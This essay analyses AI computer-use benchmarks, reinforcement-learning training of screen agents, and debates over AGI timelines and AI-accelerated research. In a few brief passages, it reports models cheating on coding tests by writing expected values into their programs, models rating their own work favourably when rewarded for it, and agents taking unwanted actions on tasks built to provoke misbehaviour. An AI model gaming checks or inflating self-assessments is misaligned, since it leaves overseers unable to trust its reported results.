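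OpenAI's main claim for GPT-6 Astra is that it is faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a partial score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task for the model, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The times come from simulations. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is small when both take the offline version, but 40 minutes is less than half the 1.6 hours a skilled person needs for the median task in the full set. In 2025, Timothy B. Lee's shopping agent took several times as long as he did.

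Astra's 72.6% is a partial score, not the share of tasks it finished. OpenAI labels it that way only in a table further down the page, and iClarified's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra With Major Gains in Computer Use and Cybersecurity* (2026) repeated the number without the label. Claude Fable 5 had almost the same partial score in Anthropic's tests and finished 36.1% of the tasks, so a reader who mistakes a partial score for a completion rate could overestimate an agent's success rate by a factor of two. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) can add to the confusion because it ranks agents by partial score and lists results from Anthropic's modified tests in the same column as results from OpenAI's offline tests. Epoch AI charts binary completion instead.

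The highest partial score is 89.3%, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports for Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1. This version may be easier than the previous one, since GPT-6 Astra scored about seven points higher on it. Anthropic's table has no figure for binary completion. In Anthropic's September tests, each extra point of partial score came with about 1.1 points of binary completion. If that pattern continued, Fable 5.2 would finish a little over half of the tasks, but this estimate is weak because it is based on only three models tested on an older version.

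### A time horizon from longer tasks

OSWorld 2.0 also helps estimate how steeply agents' success falls as computer tasks get longer. This was unknown when METR compared computer use with software, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6. The simplified calculation used earlier for OSWorld can test this assumption, because Opus 4.8 has a score on both benchmarks. It completed 83.4% of OSWorld, where the adjusted median task time is 155 seconds, and 20.6% of OSWorld 2.0, where the median is 1.6 hours. The right slope should give roughly the same 50% time horizon from either benchmark.

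| Assumed slope | Horizon from OSWorld | Horizon from OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 107 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 0.6 | 17 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 1.2 | 7 minutes | 44 minutes |

The two estimates agree exactly at a slope of about 0.57, so METR's assumption looks reasonable, though this check is rough. OSWorld's human times come from students new to the software, while those for OSWorld 2.0 are estimates for skilled users. The newer tasks are also harder in ways unrelated to length, such as messages that arrive halfway through. Some of the drop in success must come from these difficulties, so the effect of length alone may be weaker.

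With a slope of 0.6, the best agents' horizon grew from about 97 seconds in spring 2025 to about 20 minutes in May 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.8. It doubled every three to four months, which is within the range METR found for software and reasoning. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, would have a horizon of about an hour if its result on the modified tasks is comparable. Computer use therefore did not stall after 2025, but by November the best models' horizon on software had reached about a working week, which was still tens of times longer than their horizon on computer use.

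### Tests of whole projects

Using software through a screen is only part of a remote worker's job. Agents' Last Exam tests professional work with checkable results, and lets agents use commands, code and the web as well as a screen. Graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of its public tasks, according to *OSWorld 2.0*. On version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra has a pass rate of 47.5% and Fable 5.2 has 46.9%, according to Snorkel AI's leaderboard. OpenAI earlier reported 59.3% for the older GPT-6 Astra without naming the test version, so the newer model's lower score probably reflects a change in the test.

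The Remote Labor Index is closer to the idea of a drop-in remote worker, because it tests whether agents can deliver freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 succeeds on 41.3% of the projects, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1. That is a large gain for one release, but Anthropic is reporting on its own model, and the agent still fails most of the projects.

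The index also shows that a model can score high on computer use and still finish few projects. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 87.2% on OSWorld 2.1, only two points behind Fable 5.2, but its 21.3% on the Remote Labor Index is about half of Fable 5.2's score. GPT-6 Astra scores 20.8% on the index. An inability to operate software probably wasn't the main thing holding Opus 5.5 back. This complicates the sceptics' argument, because slow progress in computer use in 2025 was a poor guide to progress on whole jobs, and the faster progress in 2026 may be too.

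Results are similar for spreadsheet work. In MBABench 2.0, agents build financial models in 101 tasks written by experts. The best result on Snorkel AI's site is 15.8%, from Astra in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Astra scored half as much in ChatGPT, so the harness still matters a great deal.

### Agents in everyday use

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to offer it to all paying ChatGPT users within days. The company says Astra can fill in online forms, organise a calendar and update customer records. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI showed journalists a video of someone directing a computer by voice, and that the video looked seamless but was staged.

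Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse offer this kind of help to consumers. Their popularity is evidence of demand, which Lee doubted would appear, but it is a poor measure of how often they complete errands correctly. People may keep an agent that handles simple requests well and never give it a three-hour job. User counts may also include people who tried an agent once and abandoned it.

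A reliable consumer agent must also avoid unwanted actions, since a wrong purchase or a deleted file can do more harm than an unfinished task. OpenAI tested this on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. The rate of bad outcomes fell from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% for Astra, while Opus 5 had a rate of 11.5%. These rates can't be applied to ordinary use because of how the tasks were chosen, but the ninefold improvement from Sol to Astra is encouraging. Measuring everyday reliability directly would require repeating the same errands many times on live sites, as in OpenAI's small Operator trial of January 2025, and recording side effects as well as successes.

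## Why did training improve coding and mathematics before computer use?

Reinforcement learning needs a large supply of tasks that a program can grade. Mathematics and coding already had one when reasoning models appeared in late 2024. For computer use, someone first had to build such tasks, and the largest open collection dates only from May 2026. Inaccurate clicking and the labs' priorities also held agents back.

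### One training cycle for each

Suppose a contest problem has the answer 204. A developer gives the problem to a model and collects, say, eight attempts, each a long piece of text that ends in an answer. A program compares each answer with 204 and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The update then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the better attempts. In GRPO, a common training method, the size of the push for attempt $j$ depends on how its reward $r_j$ compares with the rest of the group:

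$$A_j = \frac{r_j-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts are right, the formula gives each of them about +1.7 and each wrong attempt about −0.6. If all eight fail, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them.

In one computer task from *SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to save each blog article open in Chrome to a certain folder, as a PDF named after the article's title. Each attempt needs a virtual machine with the articles already open, and can take up to 50 rounds of screenshot and action.

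| Stage | Contest problem | Computer task |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A question and its answer | An instruction, a machine in the right starting state and a checking script |
| Attempt | One piece of text | Dozens of screenshots and actions |
| Check | Compare two answers | Inspect the machine's files, settings or records |
| Reward | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0, sometimes with credit for finished parts |
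| Update | The formula above | The same formula, applied to a record full of images |

The difference in effort is largest in preparing tasks. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) estimates that an expert needs hours to write a single computer task with its starting state and script. This is consistent with OSWorld, where 369 tasks took 1,800 hours, or almost five hours each. By contrast, contest problems usually come with answers, and a lot of software comes with tests.

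Attempts at computer tasks also take a lot of computation. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes WildAWM, a system that generates demanding computer tasks, of which GPT-6 Astra solves about 60%. Another model tested on these tasks averaged 80 calls per attempt, reading a total of 4.1 million tokens (word fragments) and writing about 20,600. It read about 200 times as much as it wrote because most calls repeat much of the attempt's history. A model working on a contest problem reads only a few lines and uses nearly all its computation to write.

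Screenshots also slow down the update. A training example that contains every screenshot from an attempt is very long, but splitting the attempt into one example per round produces far too many examples. Lv and colleagues kept only about the five most recent screenshots, which cut a training step from 750 seconds to 265. With five screenshots, their agent saved the blog articles correctly in seven of eight attempts. It failed every attempt with one screenshot, when it forgot how to name the files, and with eight or more, when it got stuck repeating itself.

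Weak agents waste much of this effort. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $n$ attempts contains both a success and a failure is

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

In eight attempts at a task, an agent that succeeds half the time has a 99% chance of producing both a success and a failure, but an agent that succeeds 1% of the time has only an 8% chance. An agent that almost always fails will rarely learn anything from pass-or-fail rewards, however good the checking script is.

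### Patel's doubts about long attempts and simple methods

In May 2025, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked two Anthropic researchers why computer use should be close to solved. He suggested that it might be where language models were in 2007, with techniques and kinds of data still missing. Sholto Douglas, one of the researchers, saw no fundamental difference between computer use and software engineering, and thought computer use was only "slightly harder" to turn into tasks with clear feedback. Patel remained doubtful, and in June he described three obstacles in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025).

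One obstacle is that an agent has to work on a two-hour task for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded and reward it, and processing images takes additional compute. This helps explain why agents still leave many hours-long tasks unfinished, but it explains much less about why they were failing most of OSWorld's short tasks in spring 2025, when o3's time horizon on software was already almost two hours.

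Developers have also found ways to shorten the wait. WildAWM gives an unfinished attempt up to a tenth of the full reward, depending on how many requirements it met. Without this partial credit, the trained model's average score was 51.2% instead of 53.4%. CUA-Gym reports that its agent learned during training to send several actions at once, such as clicking File, Export and PDF, which made attempts 33% to 45% shorter.

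Patel also argued that simple methods take longer to get working than it seems in hindsight. His example was the time from GPT-4 to o1, which he put at two years, although OpenAI released o1-preview after 18 months. If training on mathematics and code took that long, he reasoned, computer use should be harder still, because there is less data and the kind of input is unfamiliar. The work on screenshots is a good example of the fiddly engineering he had in mind. But researchers could reuse methods such as GRPO, which came from work on mathematics. GPT-5.4 passed the students' OSWorld score 18 months after o1-preview, so short computer tasks took no longer than the step from GPT-4 to o1-preview.

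### Missing data or missing places to practise?

The other obstacle Patel described was the lack of recorded computer use comparable to the enormous stock of text from which models had learned language. He borrowed an analogy from *How to fully automate software engineering* (2025), in which Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu wrote that training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980 would have failed even with enough computing power.

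Erdil and two colleagues, who founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, agreed with the sceptics that reinforcement learning produced models that were good at the tasks they practised but generalised poorly. They attributed this to the environments used for training. They wrote that the tools there were so limited that a person would struggle to learn engineering with them, and that Slack's connector for AI models didn't even offer search. They expected richer and more varied environments to produce more general skills, much as larger collections of text had done. Mechanize has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but other researchers can test it. The argument was about software engineering, so it can't by itself explain why coding improved before computer use.

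According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, soon ran out of public examples of computer use, and many of those examples recorded what people did but not why. The company installed recording software on annotators' own computers and had them think aloud as they worked. It recruited experts as well as novices who had to work out how to use unfamiliar programs.

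Later work suggests that a capable model needs few recordings. WildAWM trained a mid-sized Alibaba model to imitate 100 recorded runs by a larger model, then let it practise on 208 tasks. Its average score on eight other benchmarks rose from 42.8% to 53.4%. Practice without the recordings raised it to 48.1%, about half the gain. Patel had allowed for this possibility, since training on text might already teach a model a lot about how interfaces work. However, Alibaba's model could already complete a third of OSWorld's tasks, and its developers may have trained it on many unpublished recordings.

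Recorded runs matter more for a model that rarely succeeds on its own. A smaller Alibaba model succeeded in 0.4% of attempts at tasks of this kind, so a group of four attempts would contain a success less than 2% of the time. After it was trained to imitate recorded runs, its success rate was 21.6%, which gives reinforcement learning successes to reinforce.

### Yu Su and Moravec's paradox

In *Computer Use* (2025), Yu Su, who helped create Online-Mind2Web, thinks the gap between mathematics and computer use repeats an older pattern in AI. By the mid-1960s, programs could prove theorems and beat strong amateurs at checkers. But when MIT students were assigned a summer project to write a program that described the objects in a picture, it turned into years of work. The roboticist Hans Moravec later observed that it is comparatively easy to make machines reason like adults and very hard to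 give them a one-year-old's perception and movement.

Su argues that computer use is harder to automate partly because every website has its own conventions, while mathematics and code follow formal rules. GitHub has "issues" where Jira has "tickets" and Trello has "cards", and some shops require a login before payment while others ask for it afterwards. People also rely on knowledge that they rarely write down, such as who has to approve a purchase or which brand of groceries the household prefers. These reasons differ from the usual explanation of Moravec's paradox, which is that evolution has refined perception over hundreds of millions of years, and that perception is hard to copy because it works mostly without our noticing. That explanation applies less well to tasks like filling in an expenses form.

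Those reasons apply better to long office jobs than to short tests. Agents in 2024 failed most of OSWorld's tasks, even though those tasks involve no unwritten purchasing rules. Su also thought it implausible that one model could capture the endless variety of interfaces. By 2026, single general models had passed the human baseline on short tasks, though weaker models still struggled with unfamiliar systems. Computer use also seems to have progressed faster than the parallel with vision would suggest. Computers took about five decades to learn to describe pictures, while agents passed the students on OSWorld less than two years after the benchmark appeared.

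### Can a program check computer work?

Many screen tasks, including OSWorld's, already have verifiable rewards, so poor verification can't be the whole explanation. The difficulty, as Lv and colleagues point out, is that a screen task starts out as only an instruction and a running program.

AI can now produce the starting states and checking scripts that computer-use training lacked. In *CUA-Gym*, one agent builds the starting state and an example of the finished state. Another writes the checking script without seeing how the first agent worked, because an agent that did both jobs would tend to check for its own steps instead of the result. The agents repeat this until the script can tell the starting state from the finished one. Further filtering left 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, 94 of which are imitation web applications.

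The generated tasks can be elaborate. In one example from WildAWM, a technician needs a surge protector for a display wall in a sports bar. The agent has to find the approval in a chat, write a script to rank the candidates, and choose between two products with identical specifications by looking at their photographs. It then adds the right one to the shopping basket, writes a note and messages a colleague. Four scripts check the results. Generating tasks like this takes considerable compute, since the generating model had to read about 70 million tokens on average for each accepted task.

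The scripts are also sometimes wrong. Human experts agreed with Lv and colleagues' scripts 82.5% of the time, so roughly one verdict in six was wrong, but the agent still improved a great deal. ByteDance used an AI judge for many website tasks and found that it often marked failed attempts as successful. Training worked anyway, perhaps because failed attempts contain many correct steps. But training can tolerate only so many errors. When the WildAWM team left out the stage that compares scripts with two AI judges, a small model trained on the resulting data completed 3.8% of held-out tasks instead of 21.6%.

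A check of the final state can also miss damage along the way, such as an agent deleting a file and then recreating it, and some work has no obvious check. But coding has similar problems. Tests can't easily show whether code will be easy to maintain, and Douglas told Patel that models sometimes cheat by writing the expected values into their programs. Easy checking did give coding and mathematics a head start, as the sceptics said, but any who thought computer use couldn't be checked were wrong.

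A forum comment, *There are no new ideas only new datasets*, made the same diagnosis and proposed having AI play the 150,000 games on Steam and recording which ones it beat. The commenter expected a sudden leap once such a dataset existed. In *CUA-Gym*, the benefit was more gradual. Results improved as the number of training tasks rose from 1,400 to 3,000 to 12,000, with no sign of levelling off at 12,000.

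### Did the training carry over to unfamiliar software?

The table shows how four projects changed their models' scores. The starting scores are those of the original models, except ByteDance's, which come from just before reinforcement learning.

| Project | Practised on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-2 | Mostly browser tasks | OSWorld | 43.0% | 47.5% |
| UI-TARS-2 | Mostly browser tasks | AndroidWorld (phones) | 64.6% | 73.3% |
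| SCALECUA | OSWorld's own applications | OSWorld | 41.8% | 68.7% |
| CUA-Gym, larger model | Desktop programs and imitation web apps | OSWorld-Verified | 62.2% | 72.6% |
| CUA-Gym, larger model | Desktop programs and imitation web apps | WebArena | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| WildAWM, mid-sized model | Synthetic personal computers | OSWorld-Verified | 33.2% | 49.2% |
| WildAWM, mid-sized model | Synthetic personal computers | WebArena | 53.5% | 67.3% |
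| WildAWM, mid-sized model | Synthetic personal computers | OSWorld 2.0 (partial score) | 13.2% | 21.7% |

The largest gain, 27 points for SCALECUA, is the weakest evidence of general skill because Lv and colleagues trained their agent on tasks they had generated in the same ten application areas that OSWorld tests. Such practice can make a large difference. In CUA-Gym, the larger model gained ten points on OSWorld but only two on WebArena, whose websites it had not practised on. Two points from a single training run could easily be chance, though the smaller model gained 3.7.

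UI-TARS-2 and WildAWM give better evidence of transfer. ByteDance trained UI-TARS-2 mainly in browsers, and it improved on desktops and phones. WildAWM's model improved on all eight outside benchmarks, although its practice computers included copies of 15 real websites, some of which may also appear in the tests. Its 14-point gain on WebArena is much larger than CUA-Gym's, but the two projects differ in too many ways to say why. On OSWorld 2.0, WildAWM's model remained far behind GPT-6 Astra, which scored 60.8% with the same harness. The smaller WildAWM model improved only from 0.9% to 1.0% on that benchmark.

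Results from CUA-Gym give some support to Mechanize's prediction about variety. With 3,000 recorded runs in total, a model that learned from 80 environments did slightly better than one that learned from 10. But doubling the number of runs from the 80 environments helped more, so variety was useful but wasn't the main limit in that test.

Skills can also transfer between tools and the screen. ByteDance trained one agent only through the screen and another with both the screen and extra tools. The second agent had half as much screen practice, yet it did better when both could use only the screen. This is some evidence against the view that skill with code and tools has little to do with skill at operating programs.

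### Clicking, images, priorities and security

Inaccurate clicking explains a good part of the early failures, as o3's improvement with Jedi showed. Douglas was too optimistic about the general models of the time when he told Patel that seeing the screen was already solved because models could draw boxes around objects. Specialised models were further along, and ByteDance notes that they had quickly mastered early tests of finding a button on the screen. The strongest agents now click fairly reliably, so clicking can explain little of the remaining gap.

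Low computer-use scores also partly reflect how awkward it is to work through a screen, which can hold back a model that knows what to do. UI-TARS-2 answered 7.0% of a set of difficult web research questions when it could only look at pages and click, and 29.6% when it also had other tools.

The computing power needed to process images is a less convincing explanation. Patel raised it in the interview, and Douglas replied that it was "not that bad". Lv and colleagues' training speed-up suggests that images did slow training, but that engineers could reduce the problem. The WildAWM team generated its tasks and trained its models on eight Nvidia chips, in runs of a few thousand attempts. Training a leading model would take far more computing power, but the leading labs have far more chips.

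Douglas himself told Patel that labs had put their effort elsewhere. He said coding was more valuable and easier to improve, so it made sense to assign the next researcher to it. He added that researchers admire the abilities they judge themselves on, which tend to include contest mathematics but not Excel. He was in a position to know, though it also suited Anthropic to describe the weakness as a matter of staffing. The rapid gains of 2026 fit his explanation if labs did shift their effort to computer use. They fit the data explanation equally well, because that effort would also have produced new tasks and environments.

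Security risks probably held back products more than they lowered test scores. Su warned that computer-use agents are exposed to many kinds of attack and can do substantial harm, which is a good reason to restrict what they may do in a real account. But these risks can't explain failures on OSWorld, where agents work inside an isolated virtual machine. They did make training harder, because an agent that learns by trial and error on live websites may do real damage. Live sites also require logins, limit visits and can't be reset after each attempt, so the CUA-Gym team built imitations of them.

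### What the labs have not said

The open studies show that this kind of training works, but they can't show how OpenAI and Anthropic achieved their gains in 2026. Patel asked Douglas whether labs would have to build a separate practice environment for every skill. Douglas described a trade-off between paying people to build such environments and spending more on computing, but said he couldn't discuss how labs were balancing the two.

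OSWorld scores could have risen because reasoning learned from mathematics and code helped models use computers, or because models practised on huge numbers of screen tasks. If practice explains most of the rise, the gains are weaker evidence about how models will perform in jobs for which nobody has built practice tasks. ByteDance reports "substantial transfer" from general reinforcement learning to agent tasks but gives no figures. It also found that its agent reasoned less at each step as it trained on screen tasks, which suggests that the agent was learning how interfaces behave more than how to think for longer.

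Researchers could test this directly by training one copy of a model only on mathematics and code, training another on screen tasks as well, and comparing them on software that neither had practised with. Outside researchers would struggle to run this test cleanly, because even open models have already been trained in ways their developers only partly describe.

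## Is the gap a reason to expect AGI later?

The argument that slow agents mean distant AGI has four premises:

1. In 2024 and 2025, AI improved a great deal at mathematics and coding but only a little at computer use.
2. The gains in mathematics and coding depended on cheap checking and plentiful data.
3. Most valuable work offers neither.
4. AI has to be able to do that work before it counts as AGI or transforms the economy.

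If all four are true, rapid progress in mathematics and coding is weak evidence that AGI is near. To conclude that AGI will come later, a sceptic also has to assume that researchers won't soon find a way to supply the missing checks and data or to train models that need less of them. Much of the dispute is about that assumption.

### The sceptics' versions

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, came closest to making the whole argument. In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), he predicted that reinforcement learning "will not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". He expected it to produce reliable tools for some fixed tasks, but expected those tools to fail when moved to other tasks. In his view, a model can do one task and fail at a very similar one, even though any person who could do the first could also do the second.

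Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had worked there on an early agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the industry was in the "decade of agents", not the year of agents. He thought of an agent as an intern, and said nobody would hire one yet because agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use computers and didn't remember what people told them. He guessed that fixing all this would take about ten years, and said the figure came from intuition. Since computer use was only one of these problems, progress on it alone would not have changed his mind.

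In "Where's my ten-minute AGI?", Epoch AI asked why people still write their own emails if AI can do hour-long software tasks half the time. It answered that time horizons differ greatly between domains, that real jobs need far more than 50% reliability, and that tasks come bundled with context the AI doesn't have. It was warning readers not to treat METR's software results as a forecast of automation. OSWorld was its example of a domain with short horizons, but it didn't expect agents to stay bad at short screen tasks. In a footnote, it predicted that they would pass 85% on OSWorld by the end of 2025.

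The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made a more general version of this argument for decades. He argues that neural networks do well on problems close to their training examples and poorly on others, and he sees unreliable agents as another example of this weakness. He thinks AGI will need additional methods, such as explicit reasoning with symbols.

Patel's main worry in his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast was that models don't learn on the job, and computer use came second. He returned to on-the-job learning in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*.

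None of these sceptics thought AGI was impossible. Patel and Karpathy doubted only that it was close, and Patel expected it within "the next decade or two". Ruthenis and Marcus doubted that language models would lead to AGI. Ruthenis thought the current approach would never reach it, but he guessed that somebody would find the missing ideas in 5 to 15 years, so his bear case allowed for AGI about as early as Karpathy's estimate did.

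Ruthenis also wrote that if AI solved mathematics, which he thought unlikely, he wouldn't know what to expect and the rest of his predictions might be wrong. By November 2026, Patel had reported in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. This is enough to give Ruthenis's other predictions less weight than they had in 2025, even though one problem isn't all of mathematics.

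### Were the gains in computer use small?

METR estimated that computer use in 2025 was about two years behind coding but improving about as fast. If it stays two years behind, someone who expected AGI in 2027 from the trend in coding should expect it in about 2029. That delay is much shorter than the decade Karpathy had in mind.

Karpathy's remark that agents "can't do computer use" was also too strong for short tasks, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had passed 60% on OSWorld a few weeks earlier. But he was asking whether he would hire an agent, and OSWorld's tasks are too short to test that.

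Patel's own experience suggests that operating a screen was only part of the models' difficulty. By June 2025, he had spent more than a hundred hours building small AI tools for his podcast to rewrite transcripts, pick out clips and help draft essays, all text-only tasks. He rated the models 5 out of 10. His friend Andy Matuschak tried many methods of getting models to write good flashcards and was never satisfied.

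This weakens the claim that computer use in particular was holding AI back, but strengthens the broader claim that models were much better at coding than at most other work, whether or not that work involved a screen.

### Did progress depend on checking and data?

Karpathy attributed the lead in coding partly to tools programmers already had. Code is text, which language models handle best, and standard software shows which lines an agent has changed. Slides are made of pictures and shapes, and no comparable tool shows what has changed in them. Patel objected that models were still mediocre at editing transcripts, which are also text. Karpathy agreed that being text wasn't enough and suggested that code is more structured than ordinary prose.

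Karpathy also thought reinforcement learning was a poor way to learn even when results are easy to check. When an attempt reaches the right answer, training strengthens every step in it, including any wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because the only feedback on the whole attempt is one number at the end. A person would review the work and decide which parts went well. The problem is presumably worse in an office task with hundreds of steps, though partial credit helps.

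One could object to the premise about checking because developers can build checkable tasks for computer use too, and have since begun to do so.

In his December essay, Patel turned this reply into a new argument for scepticism. Labs were paying a chain of companies to build practice environments for web browsers and Excel, and he saw this as a bad sign, since people don't have to rehearse every program they might use. He argued that if models would soon learn on the job, this "pre-baking" of skills was pointless, and if they wouldn't, AGI was not imminent. He quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compared the practice to earlier expert systems, for which specialists had to spell out their knowledge for programmers.

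Patel was right that a higher score after more practice is weak evidence of general ability. His either-or argument is less convincing, because a lab that expects to have a general learner in three years may still want to sell an agent that can use Excel this year. Patel pointed out that nobody needs to teach a model to make PowerPoint slides in order to automate AI research, and concluded that the labs must expect their models to go on generalising badly. But the labs may be teaching models to make slides because consultants will pay for them.

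Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that practice in enough varied environments might produce a general skill, much as Mechanize's founders had argued. He had in mind an agent that could take notes in a new situation and work out what to do. The experiments with open models modestly support this, but they don't show that an agent can learn a whole job this way.

### Does most work require learning on the job?

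Patel compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. Each student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became, but rewriting the instructions is the only way most users can teach a model anything.

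Patel's human editors, by contrast, had become very good by noticing many small things about what he and his audience liked. A model could pick up some of this within a session. If he rewrote one paragraph of an essay himself, the model's next suggestion was often better, but the improvement was gone by the next session. Summaries of earlier work helped only a little. Even in programming, he found that Claude Code would undo a hard-won improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

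Patel therefore estimated that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He was disagreeing with Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, who thought labs could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years even if the underlying models stopped improving.

In December, Patel described a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's recent work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because the answer depends on how that particular laboratory prepares its slides, and the biologist will have a different small task next week. In Patel's view, employing a person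 is worthwhile because nobody has to build a training programme for each task.

Epoch AI gave the example of a model that can write a good email reply to a job offer but lacks the information about whether the recipient wants the job. It also lacks information about what two colleagues agreed in the corridor, unless somebody recorded the conversation. Epoch AI added that splitting work into tiny pieces doesn't help, because each piece depends on what happened in the others, so an AI that could do every one-second task still couldn't run the economy.

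These examples support the premise that much valuable work lacks ready-made data, though they don't measure how much. Estimates of how much work AI could do remotely also vary. Epoch AI cites about 35% of tasks in the US economy, while Karpathy guessed that knowledge work made up 10% to 20% of the economy.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agreed with much of Patel's June essay and gave a median date of about 2032 for AI to have drastic effects. But he objected to the claim that reinforcement learning can't resemble human learning. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly, either from a colleague or by their own judgment, and adjusting. He thinks an AI could learn from the same signals.

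Greenblatt saw two reasons why this currently works less well for AI. Models are worse at judging their own work, especially when training rewards them for a favourable judgment, and they learn less from each experience. He considered both differences of degree and said both were shrinking. He added that learning on the job wasn't yet the main limit for most useful tasks. In mid-2025, models couldn't match what a software engineer did in three hours, which leaves little time for learning on the job. He thought they mostly failed because they were poor agents or were confused.

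A difference of degree can still be enormous, as in an example Kokotajlo gave in a comment on Patel's December essay. He imagined AI agents that need 1,000 times as much data as a person to get good at something, but have tens of thousands of copies at work. If 10,000 copies do the same job and pool what they learn, they collect enough experience in a tenth of the time one person needs. Pooling experience this way could work well for tax returns or customer support.

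Pooling experience across copies would work badly for the biologist's slides. Suppose a new colleague needs two weeks to learn how that laboratory prepares them. A single agent that needed 1,000 times as much experience would take about 38 years, and the laboratory doesn't have work for 10,000 copies. Kokotajlo himself recognised this kind of limit, noting that a country can't send 1,000 copies of an AI into 1,000 different wars to learn how to win one. So pooling could automate many common jobs but not the small, local tasks that fill much of a working day. To automate those, AI would have to learn from far fewer examples.

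Patel's test was whether an AI video editor would understand his preferences as well as a human editor does after six months. OSWorld 2.0 can't show how close agents are to that, because its tasks take only hours.

### Kokotajlo's reply: automate research first

Kokotajlo accepted that AGI must learn flexibly, but he expected AI to help invent the method. In June 2025, he and Patel had similar forecasts for computer use. Patel gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish in 2028. Kokotajlo thought this was about as hard as building a superhuman coder, which he expected in early 2028. They disagreed about learning on the job, which Patel expected in 2032 and Kokotajlo at the end of 2028. Kokotajlo thought that once AI could automate coding, research would speed up so much that an idea otherwise due in 2032 would arrive within the same year.

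Patel found this "super implausible" in December. He doubted that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem people had worked on for most of a century. Kokotajlo answered that the automated researcher only had to speed up the usual process of research. If a solution was 5 to 15 years away at the present pace, AI might reduce that to one to three years.

Those numbers imply research that runs five times as fast. Whether this is possible depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. If AI makes a share $f$ of research go $s$ times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

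$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. For AI to make research five times as fast overall, it would have to do at least 80% of the work, even if it did that share instantly. If it did its share ten times as fast, the share would have to be about 89%. Waiting for experiments to run is the most obvious part of the work that might not speed up.

Some evidence on the actual speed-up now comes from a small METR team that spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.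 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's overall range as roughly 1.3 to 3.

The evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* supports Kokotajlo's view that AI can speed up AI research, but it doesn't establish a factor of five. Research would also go twice as fast if AI did half the work instantly and didn't help with the other half, but it could then go no faster without help on that other half. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, the report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

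The sceptics' argument also applies to METR's measurements, which come largely from tasks with clear answers. Even if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast on those tasks, their ability to learn a job may not be improving twice as fast.

### Patel changes his mind

Patel, the argument's most prominent defender, found the acceleration persuasive. In November 2026 he wrote that he now expected superintelligence by 2030, and that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years or even months. He still doubted that models could learn on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he said that AI was still worse than people at almost everything and "can't be my video editor". He accepted much of the argument but rejected its conclusion, because he had come to think that narrow ability in AI research would lead to general ability.

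His reason was progress in mathematics. AI had solved famous problems with little sign that it could ask deep new questions. He thinks this limitation matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand things, while AI labs mainly want to know whether a change makes a model better. Patel thinks many advances come from persistence and from combining known ideas. He reports Sholto Douglas's view that researchers could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

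In response to the essay, Cindy Wu objected that Patel had skipped the hard part. Before AI can improve a measure, somebody has to define it so that a model can't score well by cheating. Patel answered that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts unseen text. Another would be how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game.

Text prediction can be measured precisely, but it is very different from learning an editor's job. The video game is closer, because it tests how fast a model learns and produces results within hours. Measuring how well a model learns a job over six months may take much longer, unless success in games turns out to predict it. Research on the ability Patel thinks is missing could therefore speed up less than research on prediction. His new argument depends on how well the quick tests can substitute for the slow ones, which nobody has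 shown yet.

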